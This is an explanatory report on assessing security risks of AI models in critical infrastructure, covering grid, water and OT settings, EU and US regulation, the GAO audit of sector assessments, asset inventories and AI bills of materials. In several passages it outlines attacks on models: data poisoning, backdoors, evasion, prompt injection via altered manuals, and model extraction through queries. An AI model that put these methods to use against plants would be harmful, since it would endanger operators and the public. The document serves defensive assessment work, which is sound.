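# Security risk assessment of AI systems in critical infrastructure

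## What is assessed: AI components in infrastructure and the basic terms of risk

A security risk assessment is a structured estimate of who might attack a system, how they could do it, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm would follow. Engineers have long carried out such assessments on computers and industrial plant. They now also need to assess the learned models that power grids, water works and railways use to forecast demand, raise alarms, advise control-room staff and sometimes move equipment. These models' behaviour is determined by data rather than written rules, so they can be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot. Hardly any such attacks have been recorded in infrastructure, so their likelihood is hard to judge.

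*Critical infrastructure* means systems such as electricity, water, transport and communications whose disruption would seriously harm safety, the economy or essential services. This is close to the US legal definition, which appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). US federal policy names 16 sectors, including dams, nuclear reactors, food and financial services. Private companies own and run many of these systems. The systems also depend on one another, so a failure at a power company can stop the pumps at a waterworks.

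The *operator* is the organisation that runs the infrastructure and uses the model (the EU AI Act calls it the deployer and uses "operator" more widely). The *provider* is the organisation that develops and supplies the model. One company can be both. They have to assess an *AI component*, which is the learned model together with the data, software and connections it needs to work.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

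*Operational technology* (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, as opposed to office IT. A fault in OT can injure people or wreck equipment. According to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, OT security therefore usually puts safety first, then integrity (nobody has tampered with data or commands) and availability (the system works when people need it), and then confidentiality.

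OT used to be separate from other networks and ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols. It now runs largely on standard computers and connects to business systems, which makes it easier to connect an AI model to a plant but also easier for an outsider to reach the plant. Because OT equipment stays in use for a long time, new software often gets its data from old devices without modern security features.

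Engineers use the *Purdue model* to describe where a device sits in a plant. It runs from level 0, where sensors measure the physical process, to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. The table's examples of AI include both existing and possible uses. They come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries.

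| Level | What sits there | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Sensor readings become training data for a predictive model |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | A lightweight model inside the controller balances load |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and staff screens for one process or line | A model detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
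| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT and corporate systems | A language model or AI agent improves workflows between engineering and the business side |

Predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3, and language models of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. An operator may also acquire AI without seeking it. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to function.

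Operators also use the levels to divide their networks. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a machine at level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at levels 0 to 2. The data that an AI component uses and produces tends to cross these divisions. A maintenance model at level 3 depends on readings from level 0. If the provider hosts the model in a cloud service, the readings leave the site and the predictions come back from outside. An assessor who examines only the computer running the model will miss most of the data's path.

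### Whether the model informs, recommends or acts

The damage a wrong output can do depends more on what the operator lets the output do than on the model's level. A model *informs* when it reports something about the plant, such as a bearing running hot, and leaves staff to decide what to do. It *recommends* when it proposes a particular action, such as taking a generator out of service next week, which a person can accept or refuse. It *acts* when its output changes the process or another system without anyone approving the change first.

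CISA uses a coarser division into passive and active systems. Passive systems make recommendations, which engineers can put through their normal change procedure. Active systems influence control directly, so a problem can escalate before staff know about it. A model inside a closed control loop (one where the output feeds back into the input) is clearly active, because its mistakes alter the readings it receives next.

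More recent examples fall into the same roles. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for planned NIST guidance on infrastructure, lists plant monitoring systems, which inform, and diagnostic assistants, which recommend. It also lists autonomous robots and AI agents that respond to cyber incidents on their own, both of which act.

Human oversight is a weaker safeguard than this division of roles suggests. A model that only informs can still cause harm by failing to raise an alarm if staff have stopped checking the gauges themselves. CISA warns of this dependence, and also of false alarms that distract staff and lead them to make errors. If tired staff accept every recommendation, a model that is meant only to recommend is in practice one that acts. The assessment should therefore record the role the model has in ordinary operation, even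 if the manual describes a different one.

The type of AI model and whether it is in service are worth recording because people often leave them out. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US agencies' reports on AI in infrastructure and often could not tell whether a use involved a generative model or a traditional predictive one, or whether it was in service yet.

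### How a model learns, and how data can change it

Conventional control software follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a set value. In machine learning, developers collect examples instead of writing rules. For instance, they might collect two years of vibration readings from pumps and a record of which pumps failed. During *training*, a program adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its predictions fit the record well enough. During *inference*, the operator runs the trained model on new readings, and for each one it calculates an output, such as the chance that the pump will fail within 30 days. The weights normally stay fixed during this stage. A large language model goes through the same two stages with text instead of vibration readings. Many operators later retrain a model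 on fresh data, so new sensor readings can affect its future weights.

The code that performs these calculations is generic and can be identical in a good model and a bad one, so an attacker does not need to change it. An attacker can instead alter the training data or a pre-trained model so that the model misbehaves (*poisoning*), alter the inputs of a finished model so that sound weights produce a wrong output (*evasion*), or hide instructions in text that a language model reads to make it act against its intended use (*prompt injection*). Checking that the installed files match the approved copy would not detect evasion or prompt injection, and it would miss poisoning that happened before approval. The attacker does not always have to break into a server, either. NIST warns that many sensors and protocols at level 0 lack authentication, so a person with access to the line can replay, modify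 or fake a reading.

### The terms of risk

Most of the vocabulary predates the current wave of AI and comes from NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. Usage still varies across AI and infrastructure, and in April 2026 Sheh and Stanley listed harmonising the key definitions as remaining work. This report uses the following definitions.

An *asset* is anything whose loss, disclosure or alteration would cause harm, including training data, model weights and sensor feeds. Weights can be sensitive because they may preserve, in statistical form, plant data that the operator would otherwise have discarded.

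A *threat* is a possible hostile act against an asset by an actor with some means and access. NIST also uses the word for human error, equipment failure and natural disasters. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit, and it may be in a procedure or a supplier relationship as well as in software.

*Likelihood* is the probability that an attack happens and succeeds within a stated period. NIST combines estimates of the chance that someone starts the attack and the chance that the attack, once started, leads to harm. GAO defines likelihood more briefly as the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", which, taken literally, leaves out whether anyone will try. This omission matters for AI because a laboratory experiment can show that an attack is possible but gives almost no information about whether someone will attempt it on a particular substation.

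*Impact* is the size of the harm. The *level of risk* is a measure that combines likelihood and impact.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms fit together. An electricity company has a model that reads temperature sensors on its transformers and recommends when to service them. The asset is the sensor feed. The threat is a former contractor who sends falsely low readings so that an overheating transformer is not serviced, and the vulnerability is that the feed has no authentication. Suppose the chance that he tries within the next year is 10%, and the chance that a transformer fails if he does is 30%. The likelihood is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3% a year. If the failure would cost €2 million, the level of risk, as an expected loss, is 0.03 × €2,000,000 = €60,000 a year.

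The theft of the company's maintenance records has a likelihood of 20% a year and would cost €100,000, so the expected loss is €20,000 a year. The false readings deserve attention first, even though they are much less likely. If the company adds a second, independent sensor and the contractor's chance of success drops from 30% to 5%, the expected loss from his attack falls to €10,000 a year and the theft becomes the first priority.

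Nobody has good evidence for the 10% figure. If the true figure is 1%, the original risk was €6,000 and the company put its priorities in the wrong order.

Multiplication is only one way to combine likelihood and impact. NIST prescribes no formula, and many organisations grade each from "very low" to "very high" and use a table to turn each pair of grades into a level of risk. A certain loss of €60,000 every year and a 3% chance each year of losing €2 million have the same expected loss, but infrastructure operators care about the difference because only the second involves a blackout. NIST also allows assessors to record different kinds of harm as separate values, which makes sense wherever those harms include injuries.

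### Attacks on AI, and the risks next to them

In December 2023 guidance summarised by GAO, CISA sorted AI risks to infrastructure into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. This report focuses on attacks targeting AI systems, but the other two categories also matter because each affects how an assessor rates such an attack.

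An attacker's use of AI matters where it makes infrastructure easier to attack. Crichton and colleagues, reporting on a June 2024 workshop with government, industry and infrastructure representatives, wrote that AI tools lower the barrier to entry because they help an attacker digest large amounts of information at low cost. They added that AI does not by itself create a new threat, since capable groups were already attacking infrastructure. In the terms above, a lower barrier raises the likelihood, because more people have the means to try and more of those who try succeed. AI models have become far more capable since that workshop, so a 2024 estimate of the skill an attack requires is probably too high today.

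Failures of design and implementation matter where an accident and an attack look alike. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of an outside attacker, a malicious administrator, an administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. The causes are even harder to tell apart in learned models, whose accuracy can decay because the plant has changed since training (*drift*) or because someone has slowly poisoned the model. Poisoning can also be accidental, and CISA refers to "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning".

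The harm is the same whether an accident or an attack causes it, so assessors can use a single estimate of impact for both. They need to estimate the likelihoods separately. Maintenance records and failure statistics are available for accidents, while for attacks NIST has assessors consider an adversary's intent, capability and targeting. An operator who attributes every odd prediction to drift will never build up a record of attacks to learn from.

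### The order of the work

Assessors can start from threats, assets or vulnerabilities, and the activities are the same in each case. NIST notes that the starting point can bias the result and cause people to overlook some risks, so a second pass from a different starting point is useful. The sequence below starts from assets and merges NIST's process with the six activities that GAO expects of an AI risk assessment.

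1. The assessors write down the purpose and scope of the assessment, its method, its sources and its assumptions.
2. They identify each use of AI within that scope, with its Purdue level and its role, and list the assets it depends on.
3. They estimate the impact if someone steals, alters or disables those assets.
4. They identify the threats to each asset, usually with the help of a *threat catalogue*, a published list of known attacks.
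5. They look for the vulnerabilities that would let each threat succeed, taking account of the protections already in place.
6. They estimate the likelihood of each attack over a stated period.
7. They combine likelihood and impact into a level of risk and rank the results.
8. They choose measures and record which risk each measure is meant to reduce.
9. They report the results to the people who must decide, and repeat the work when the model, the plant or the threats change.

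## Who must assess AI risks, and what the first US assessments left out

Some organisations must by law carry out parts of this work, while others are only advised to. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI products and puts most of its duties on the provider. NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity in essential services, puts duties on the operator, none of them specific to AI. US operators have general security duties in some sectors and much voluntary guidance on AI. The US government ordered its agencies to assess AI risks in every infrastructure sector by early 2024, and GAO's audit of the results shows which steps the agencies skipped.

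### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its main security requirements for systems that it classes as *high-risk*. Point 2 of its Annex III covers AI systems that the provider intends as *safety components* in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems are included because a failure could endanger life on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity, according to Recital 55, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. The list is shorter than the US list of 16 sectors. It omits banks, hospitals and railways, although other parts of the Act cover some of the AI used there.

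Recital 55 describes "safety components" as those that directly protect the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety, such as systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* tightened the definition when it amended the Act in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger that health and safety. The provider decides the intended purpose. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

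Suppose a waterworks runs three models. The first monitors pressure in the mains and raises an alarm before a pipe bursts, so it is high-risk. The second detects intruders on the company's network, so the cybersecurity exclusion covers it. The third schedules the pumps to save electricity. That is performance optimisation, but if a bad schedule could empty the tank that supplies the fire hydrants, the exception applies and the model is high-risk.

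Recital 55, from the old text, describes safety components as things the infrastructure does not need in order to function. That seems to exclude the pump scheduler, because a waterworks needs its pumps to run. The amended articles contain no such condition. Articles are binding and recitals only help to interpret them, so a cautious provider would treat the scheduler as high-risk.

An AI system's legal class is a poor guide to what an assessor should examine. An attacker who stops the intrusion detection model from detecting attacks can more easily reach everything else in the plant, yet the Act sets no special requirements for that model.

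### What the provider must do, and what is left to the operator

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it includes measures against the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A provider cannot show that its protection suits the risks without first estimating them, so the article in effect requires the provider to carry out a risk assessment.

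The Act divides the main duties as follows.

| Subject | Provider | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Runs a risk management process over the system's whole life | Has no separate duty to assess security risk |
| Data | Ensures the quality of training and test data | Ensures that the input data under its control are relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent, trained people to do so |
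| Records | Writes the technical documentation and builds in logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Use | Supplies instructions for use | Follows them and watches how the system performs |
| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities | Informs the provider and the authorities |

The Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but it exempts the infrastructure systems in Annex III, point 2. Providers of these systems assess their own conformity, so no outside body has to check their work. An operator that wants an independent view of whether someone could poison its pressure model has to commission one.

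An operator can also become a provider unintentionally. If a utility gives a general-purpose language model a safety task in the control room, the utility takes on the provider's duties for that system. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the original provider must then give the utility adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a utility should look for that clause before it starts building.

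The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### The postponed dates

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU said it postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

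Some models will be exempt from the requirements even after December 2027. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the EU market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements until the design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not make clear whether routine retraining on fresh sensor data counts as a significant change, which is a large gap for models that operators retrain every few months. An operator who buys a system in 2028 should ask when the first unit went on sale. Because OT equipment stays in use for so long, exempt models could still be running well into the 2040s.

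### What NIS2 adds for operators

NIS2 covers more kinds of infrastructure than point 2 of Annex III. Its own Annex I includes shipping companies, railway companies and the managers of railway tracks. Because it is a directive, each member state turns it into national law, and the details vary.

Operators covered by NIS2 must take proportionate measures to manage the risks to the networks and information systems they use. These measures include risk analysis policies and attention to supplier security. An AI component that reads plant data is part of such a system, so the operator must consider it whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. When deciding what is proportionate, the operator must consider how likely incidents are and how severe they would be, but the directive prescribes no method for estimating either.

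Under NIS2, senior managers must approve the operator's security measures and can be liable for failures. After a significant incident, the operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and a modest turnover, which leaves out many small utilities unless their government decides otherwise.

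### The draft standard prEN 18282

Neither law explains how to carry out an assessment. For the AI Act that is the job of technical standards. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has formally cited, the authorities presume that its product meets the matching legal requirement. The standard intended for Article 15(5) is *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft with the number prEN 18282 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It sets out seven stages:

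1. *Circumstances.* The provider describes the system's scope, its operating context and its assets, with the help of a mandatory annex on AI-specific assets.
2. *Vulnerabilities.* It identifies weaknesses that come from the use of AI and links them to threats and measures.
3. *Threats.* It identifies the attacks that could exploit those weaknesses.
4. *Risks.* It determines which risks are relevant and decides which to accept.
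5. *Measures.* It selects ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. A separate clause deals with threats to generative models.
6. *Tests.* It tries out poisoning, hostile inputs and attacks on confidentiality, with stated assumptions about what the attacker knows and criteria for passing.
7. *Documents.* It records all of this and writes the instructions for use that the operator will receive.

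The draft puts vulnerabilities before threats, the reverse of the order in the previous section. The order matters little as long as the assessor links the two. The term "data poisoning" needs more care, because the draft uses it more broadly than this report does, to include tampering with data that a finished model retrieves while it is working.

prEN 18282 covers only the problems that are specific to AI. Ordinary security of servers, networks and software stays outside its scope, and the draft does not set up a risk management system of its own. It feeds its findings into the one that the provider already has to run. It also allows for immature techniques: if a measure is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. That seems sensible while defences are still developing, but it also gives a provider room to argue its way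 out of an expensive measure.

The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so in principle every assessment under it needs a probability. But it defines probability loosely. The probability can be a subjective judgement or a measured frequency, and can be expressed in words such as "unlikely" or in numbers.

Guidance on how to reach that judgement would naturally belong in Clause 9, on determining risks. The clause is little more than a page long, while the measures take up about twelve. Its headings cover general requirements, deciding which cybersecurity risks are relevant, and accepting risks and linking them to control measures. None of them mentions estimating a probability, and there is little room for a detailed method. A provider could probably follow the seven stages carefully and still have to look elsewhere for a way to rate likelihood.

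The draft standard, prEN 18282, is also late. It was due to go out for public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, by 27 August 2025, but went out on 7 May 2026. In mid-2026 its catalogue entry showed it still at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. No revised text seems to have appeared since. Until the EU cites the final version, following the draft gives a provider no legal protection, but an operator can already use the draft's headings to check what a supplier has and has not examined.

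### What binds operators in the US

US requirements depend on the sector. Owners of the high-voltage grid must follow cybersecurity standards. Under a 2018 law, community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks every five years, including the security of their computers and automated systems. An AI component in the control room falls within such an assessment like any other software, but neither set of rules requires the assessor to look for poisoning or evasion.

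The documents that do discuss AI are advisory. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, as are the safety guidelines for infrastructure owners that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, issued in April 2024.

The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators to report attacks. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 28 September that key details of the rules were still uncertain. The reports could eventually give assessors a record of real incidents, provided operators recognise attacks on AI models.

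### The GAO audit of the first sector assessments

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 gave nine federal agencies 90 days to report on the risks of AI in the infrastructure sectors they look after. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for a subsector. GAO compared all of them with its six activities and published the results in December 2024.

| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
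|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify protective measures | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match the measures to the risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

"Fully" means that the assessment contained every element of the activity, and "partly" means that it contained at least one. Most assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and impact, but only one gave any likelihood. None of the 17 gave a level of risk, because none had a measure that combined likelihood with impact. GAO withheld the names of the sectors because the information might be sensitive, so other agencies cannot look up how their colleagues estimated the one likelihood.

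The assessments also fell short on the last activity, which GAO attributes partly to the missing risk levels. One agency wrote that several strategies existed for keeping networks reliable but did not name them. Another listed measures against attackers who use AI but did not link any of them to a particular risk. In the transformer example from the previous section, an assessment without risk levels would list the false sensor readings, the stolen maintenance records and the second sensor, but the company would not know what to pay for first.

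The agencies and CISA said the assessments had gaps because 90 days was too short, uses of AI were changing quickly, and the sectors had little data on those uses or their risks. CISA officials added that historical data might remain scarce. Another explanation was that most agencies had followed a DHS template from late 2023, which did not include instructions to assess the likelihood or level of risk, or to match mitigation measures to risks.

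The template probably explains most of the pattern. The agencies did well on uses and measures, which it covered, and badly on the three things it omitted. The short deadline cannot explain why 16 of the 17 assessments had a full set of measures and only one had a likelihood. Still, a better template would not have supplied the missing data, and an agency required to give a likelihood might have guessed. A later section discusses why likelihood is so hard to give for learned models.

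DHS revised the template in August 2024, asking agencies to match measures to uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the new version still did not fully address likelihood or level of risk. A November 2024 DHS framework covered impact but again left out likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS close the gaps quickly and share the result with all agencies. DHS agreed and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025.

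That guidance has not come. GAO's latest status note, from February 2026, lists the recommendation as open, with completion estimated for 31 March 2027, two years after the original date. DHS explained that the government had paused the wider infrastructure policy, National Security Memorandum 22, for a review. It did not expect final guidance from the review before June 2026, and agencies would then need time to act on it. President Trump had also revoked Executive Order 14110, and with it the order's requirement for yearly assessments, on 20 January 2025, days before the second round was due.

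These assessments covered whole sectors. An operator has an easier task in one respect, because it knows its own plant, its suppliers and who has access. But an operator that copies the structure of the federal template will probably make the same omission.

### CISA's withdrawn assessments

Large utilities can hire consultants to do this work, but small ones often relied on free security assessments by CISA's regional staff. Geller (2026) reported on 1 September, in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, that the agency was ending six of these assessments. The six covered general resilience (in a full and a short version), ransomware readiness, incident management, dependence on suppliers, and existing security controls.

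CISA's stated aim was to reduce redundancy, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. Tatyana Bolton, who heads the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, gave a different explanation in a later version of Geller's report, saying that "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner".

None of the six was an assessment of AI. Losing them still matters because an AI component depends on the ordinary security around it, and because the supplier assessment covered the kind of dependence an operator has on a provider that hosts its model in the cloud. A waterworks with one part-time IT person now has to find weaknesses in these areas without the adviser.

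CISA now directs operators to *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a set of measurable actions that should give an organisation a basic level of security. The goals help an operator decide what to do next, but they are not an assessment of its particular plant. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Alger (2026) in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, suggests using older versions of CISA's free evaluation software, which still contain all six assessments. An operator could use these to find its weaknesses and then use the goals to set priorities, but it would have to interpret the assessment results alone.

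It is uncertain how much small operators have lost. Calderone points out that the US has about 50,000 small water utilities, more than CISA's regional staff could ever have visited, and that no public figures show how many operators used the assessments or whether the assessments helped. Healey (2026) argues in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* that the government must replace the assessments with something better.

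Replacements exist only in some places. Project Watershed 250 offers water utilities in Texas free vulnerability assessments and simulated attacks, and its backers plan to expand it nationwide. In October 2026 the White House extended the approach to hospitals in South Carolina, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*. CISA also plans to review its services over a year, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026). A small operator planning an assessment for 2027 therefore cannot yet be sure what federal help will be available.

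## Setting the scope, listing the assets and rating the consequences

The scope of an assessment limits which threats assessors find, because they look up threats only to the assets they have listed. If they leave out the server that sends a model its updates, they will not notice that someone could use that server to replace the model, even if their threat catalogue is complete.

### A scope that is too narrow

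CISA's guidance on AI in OT describes a fictional organisation that is considering using a model to plan the maintenance of an industrial generator. Generator failures cause long downtime and high costs, so the organisation wants to detect potential failures 30 days ahead. It hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.

The example names one risk, that false alarms from a poorly performing model could lead staff to replace equipment too early. A missed failure is usually worse, because the generator breaks down in service after staff have come to rely on the warnings. The stated risk also leaves out the possibility that someone might cause either error on purpose.

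The example requires the organisation to protect its aggregated data in transit and at rest, and to log any changes, but without a stated threat nobody can judge whether these measures are enough. They would not stop someone from altering a reading at the sensor, before the organisation aggregates the data.

The success targets could even hide an attack. An attacker who suppresses the model's warnings reduces the number of repairs, so maintenance costs and planned downtime fall. The project could appear to beat its targets for months until the generator fails.

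CISA presents the example as a business case, and other parts of the guidance cover manipulated models and missed detections. But a busy engineering team may well copy the one-page example and skip the rest. The example's risk line should therefore at least cover false alarms and missed failures, with an accidental and a deliberate cause for each, as well as the loss of the model and the theft of its data.

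### Drawing the boundary

Four questions are usually enough to draw the boundary of an AI component. The answers below are for the generator example, with some invented details: a supplier trains the model and runs it in a cloud service.

| Question | Answer for the generator |
|---|---|
| What function does the component serve? | It keeps the generator available. Predicting failures is only the means. |
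| What authority does it have? | On paper it recommends a service date. In practice the scheduling software books a crew unless a planner objects within two days. |
| Where do its data come from and go? | Sensor readings go to the historian and then to the supplier's cloud. Predictions come back to the scheduling software. Technicians' repair records go into the next round of training. |
| Who controls each part? | The operator controls the historian and the schedule, a contractor calibrates the sensors, and the supplier controls the weights and updates. |

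The boundary should include everything that could change the output if altered, and everything that relies on the output. CISA likewise tells operators to inventory their AI components and other components that depend on them. In the example, the boundary therefore includes the contractor's calibration tools and the scheduling software.

Teams often limit the scope to what their company owns, which leaves out the training data if they bought a finished model. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) recommends including data collection in the system diagram even if a service provider carries it out. The operator may be unable to inspect that part, but the diagram shows where the operator relies on someone else's assurances.

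The tracing has to end somewhere, since every supplier has suppliers of its own. It can reasonably stop where the operator can neither learn more nor change anything. The assessors should write down what they assume about the parts beyond that point, and who would know if an assumption stopped being true.

### What to put on the asset list

ETSI, a European standards body, makes identifying, tracking and protecting assets one of the principles of its AI security standard, EN 304 223. For an AI component in infrastructure, the asset list should contain at least the following.

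| Asset | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Anyone who alters them can change what the model learns. Fine-tuning data adapt an existing model to a particular task and often come from the operator's own plant. |
| Weights | Someone who replaces them controls every output. Someone who steals them can practise evasion in private. |
| Configuration and system prompts | These include alarm thresholds and a language model's standing instructions. Raising one threshold can silence a model whose weights are intact. |
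| Retrieval documents | A language model may look up manuals and procedures before it answers. An altered manual can produce wrong advice or carry a prompt injection. |
| Sensor inputs | False readings cause wrong outputs today, and a worse model later if the operator trains on them. |
| Outputs | An attacker can change a correct prediction on its way to the control room. |
| Update channels | They can deliver new weights, settings and software, sometimes to all of a supplier's customers. |
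| Logs | Investigators need them to tell poisoning from drift. They can also contain confidential plant data. |

Protecting the weights file does not by itself keep a model secret. An attacker who can send the model enough queries can use the answers to train a substitute that behaves similarly (Foundjem, Tidjon et al., 2025, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*). The attacker can then look for inputs that fool the substitute and try them on the original.

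The draft European standard prEN 18282 has a mandatory asset annex that is no more than two pages long. The German standards body DIN sells the draft from €149.80, and the public sample contains only the table of contents, the introduction and most of the definitions.

Those definitions largely match the table above, but they separate some items that the table groups together. prEN 18282 distinguishes training data from the validation data used to tune a model and the testing data used for a final, independent check. This distinction is worth copying, because an intruder who can alter both the training and the testing data can poison a model and make it pass its test. The draft also distinguishes the software that runs the model from the software that connects it to the operation. A fault in the connecting software could feed a sound model the readings of the wrong generator.

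The draft's categories overlap in one place, the system prompt, which counts as both configuration and *inference data* (the draft's term for what a model receives while running). An assessor should enter it once, under whichever category has an owner.

Foundjem and colleagues sort assets into five layers: data, software, storage, systems and networks. The layers help show where ordinary weaknesses expose the AI assets. For example, training data belong to the data layer, but they sit in a database in the storage layer, where a weak password may be all that protects them. The data layer also includes passwords and cryptographic keys, which people focused on the model tend to forget.

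### Finding threats from a drawing of the assets

*Threat modelling* means working out from a system's design how someone could attack it. In the asset-centred version, assessors start from the things worth protecting. Von der Assen and colleagues built a tool for this, ThreatFinderAI, which has seven steps:

1. The user names the most important asset and the property it must keep, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
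2. The user draws the system with a set of 72 shapes, each of which stands for one kind of AI asset.
3. The tool reads the assets from the drawing.
4. It looks up known threats to those assets in published catalogues.
5. The user discards the threats that do not apply.
6. The tool suggests measures against the rest.
7. The user estimates the financial losses that remain.

For the generator, the first asset listed would be the integrity of the sensor feed. The choice matters because the tool highlights threats to the first asset, and users review those threats first.

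In one test, participants used the tool to recreate a threat model that experts had made for a healthcare data platform. A second test applied it to a law firm's language model. Overall, the tool helped people identify threats, and they found it easy to use. But the experts' model may have been incomplete, and neither system controlled physical equipment. The method also depends on the user's drawing, so if the user leaves out the update channel, the tool won't identify any threats to it.

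### The AI bill of materials

Much of what belongs on the asset list is known only to the supplier. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a structured list of the components in a piece of software. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum list for AI that adds to the ordinary SBOM.

The list has 50 elements in seven groups. One group describes the SBOM itself, and the others cover the whole system, its models, its datasets, the hardware and software it runs on, its security measures and its performance. The most useful entries for an assessor are probably those on data flow, including connections to outside services, and on how the supplier uses customers' data. The entry on a model's *lineage* is also useful because it names the earlier model from which the supplier developed this one. If researchers find a backdoor in the earlier model,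 the operator can tell whether its own model is affected.

The list also includes a *hash* of each model, a short code calculated from the model's file. If anyone changes the file, the code changes. The operator can calculate the hash of the installed file and compare it with the one in the SBOM. This detects tampering that happened after the supplier made the list, but not earlier poisoning.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an SBOM entry for a system's level of autonomy, which would help to estimate the damage from a compromise. It left the entry out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules. Two waterworks could therefore have identical SBOMs even though one uses the model to advise staff and the other lets it open valves, so operators have to record the model's authority themselves.

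The G7 list is only months old, and the tools for producing such inventories are still immature. Operators who request one do have some support from the general SBOM guidance that CISA and its partners published in July 2026, which also applies to AI software and to software that a supplier hosts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) says that organisations that buy or operate software should request an SBOM that meets that guidance.

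### When the supplier will not disclose

The best time to ask suppliers about AI is before signing the contract. CISA advises operators to require suppliers to disclose any AI features, where they host the models and how they use plant data. Suppliers should also have to tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection and should keep the ability to switch off its AI features.

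Unlike a large utility, a small waterworks often cannot insist on these terms, and equipment it bought ten years ago came with no such contract, but it still has some options.

The operator can write "unknown" in the inventory when it cannot obtain a detail, as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends for a missing version number or hash. This shows the assessor that the field was not overlooked and that an assumption is needed. That assumption should be unfavourable. For example, if the supplier will not say whether it trains on customers' data, the operator should assume that it does.

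The operator can monitor the product from outside. Network logs show which external servers a device contacts, including any that the supplier did not mention. The operator can also run the same set of old sensor readings through the model after every update. If the outputs change, the supplier has changed something, even if the release notes list only a new screen layout. This test will probably miss a backdoor triggered by a rare signal, because the old readings are unlikely to contain that signal.

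The operator can limit what the product does. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the OT network. The operator can also keep its conventional controls ready to take over. A model that only provides information may be acceptable even if its record has several unknowns. If a model acts on the plant and the supplier will disclose nothing about it, the operator should probably switch it off or buy a different product.

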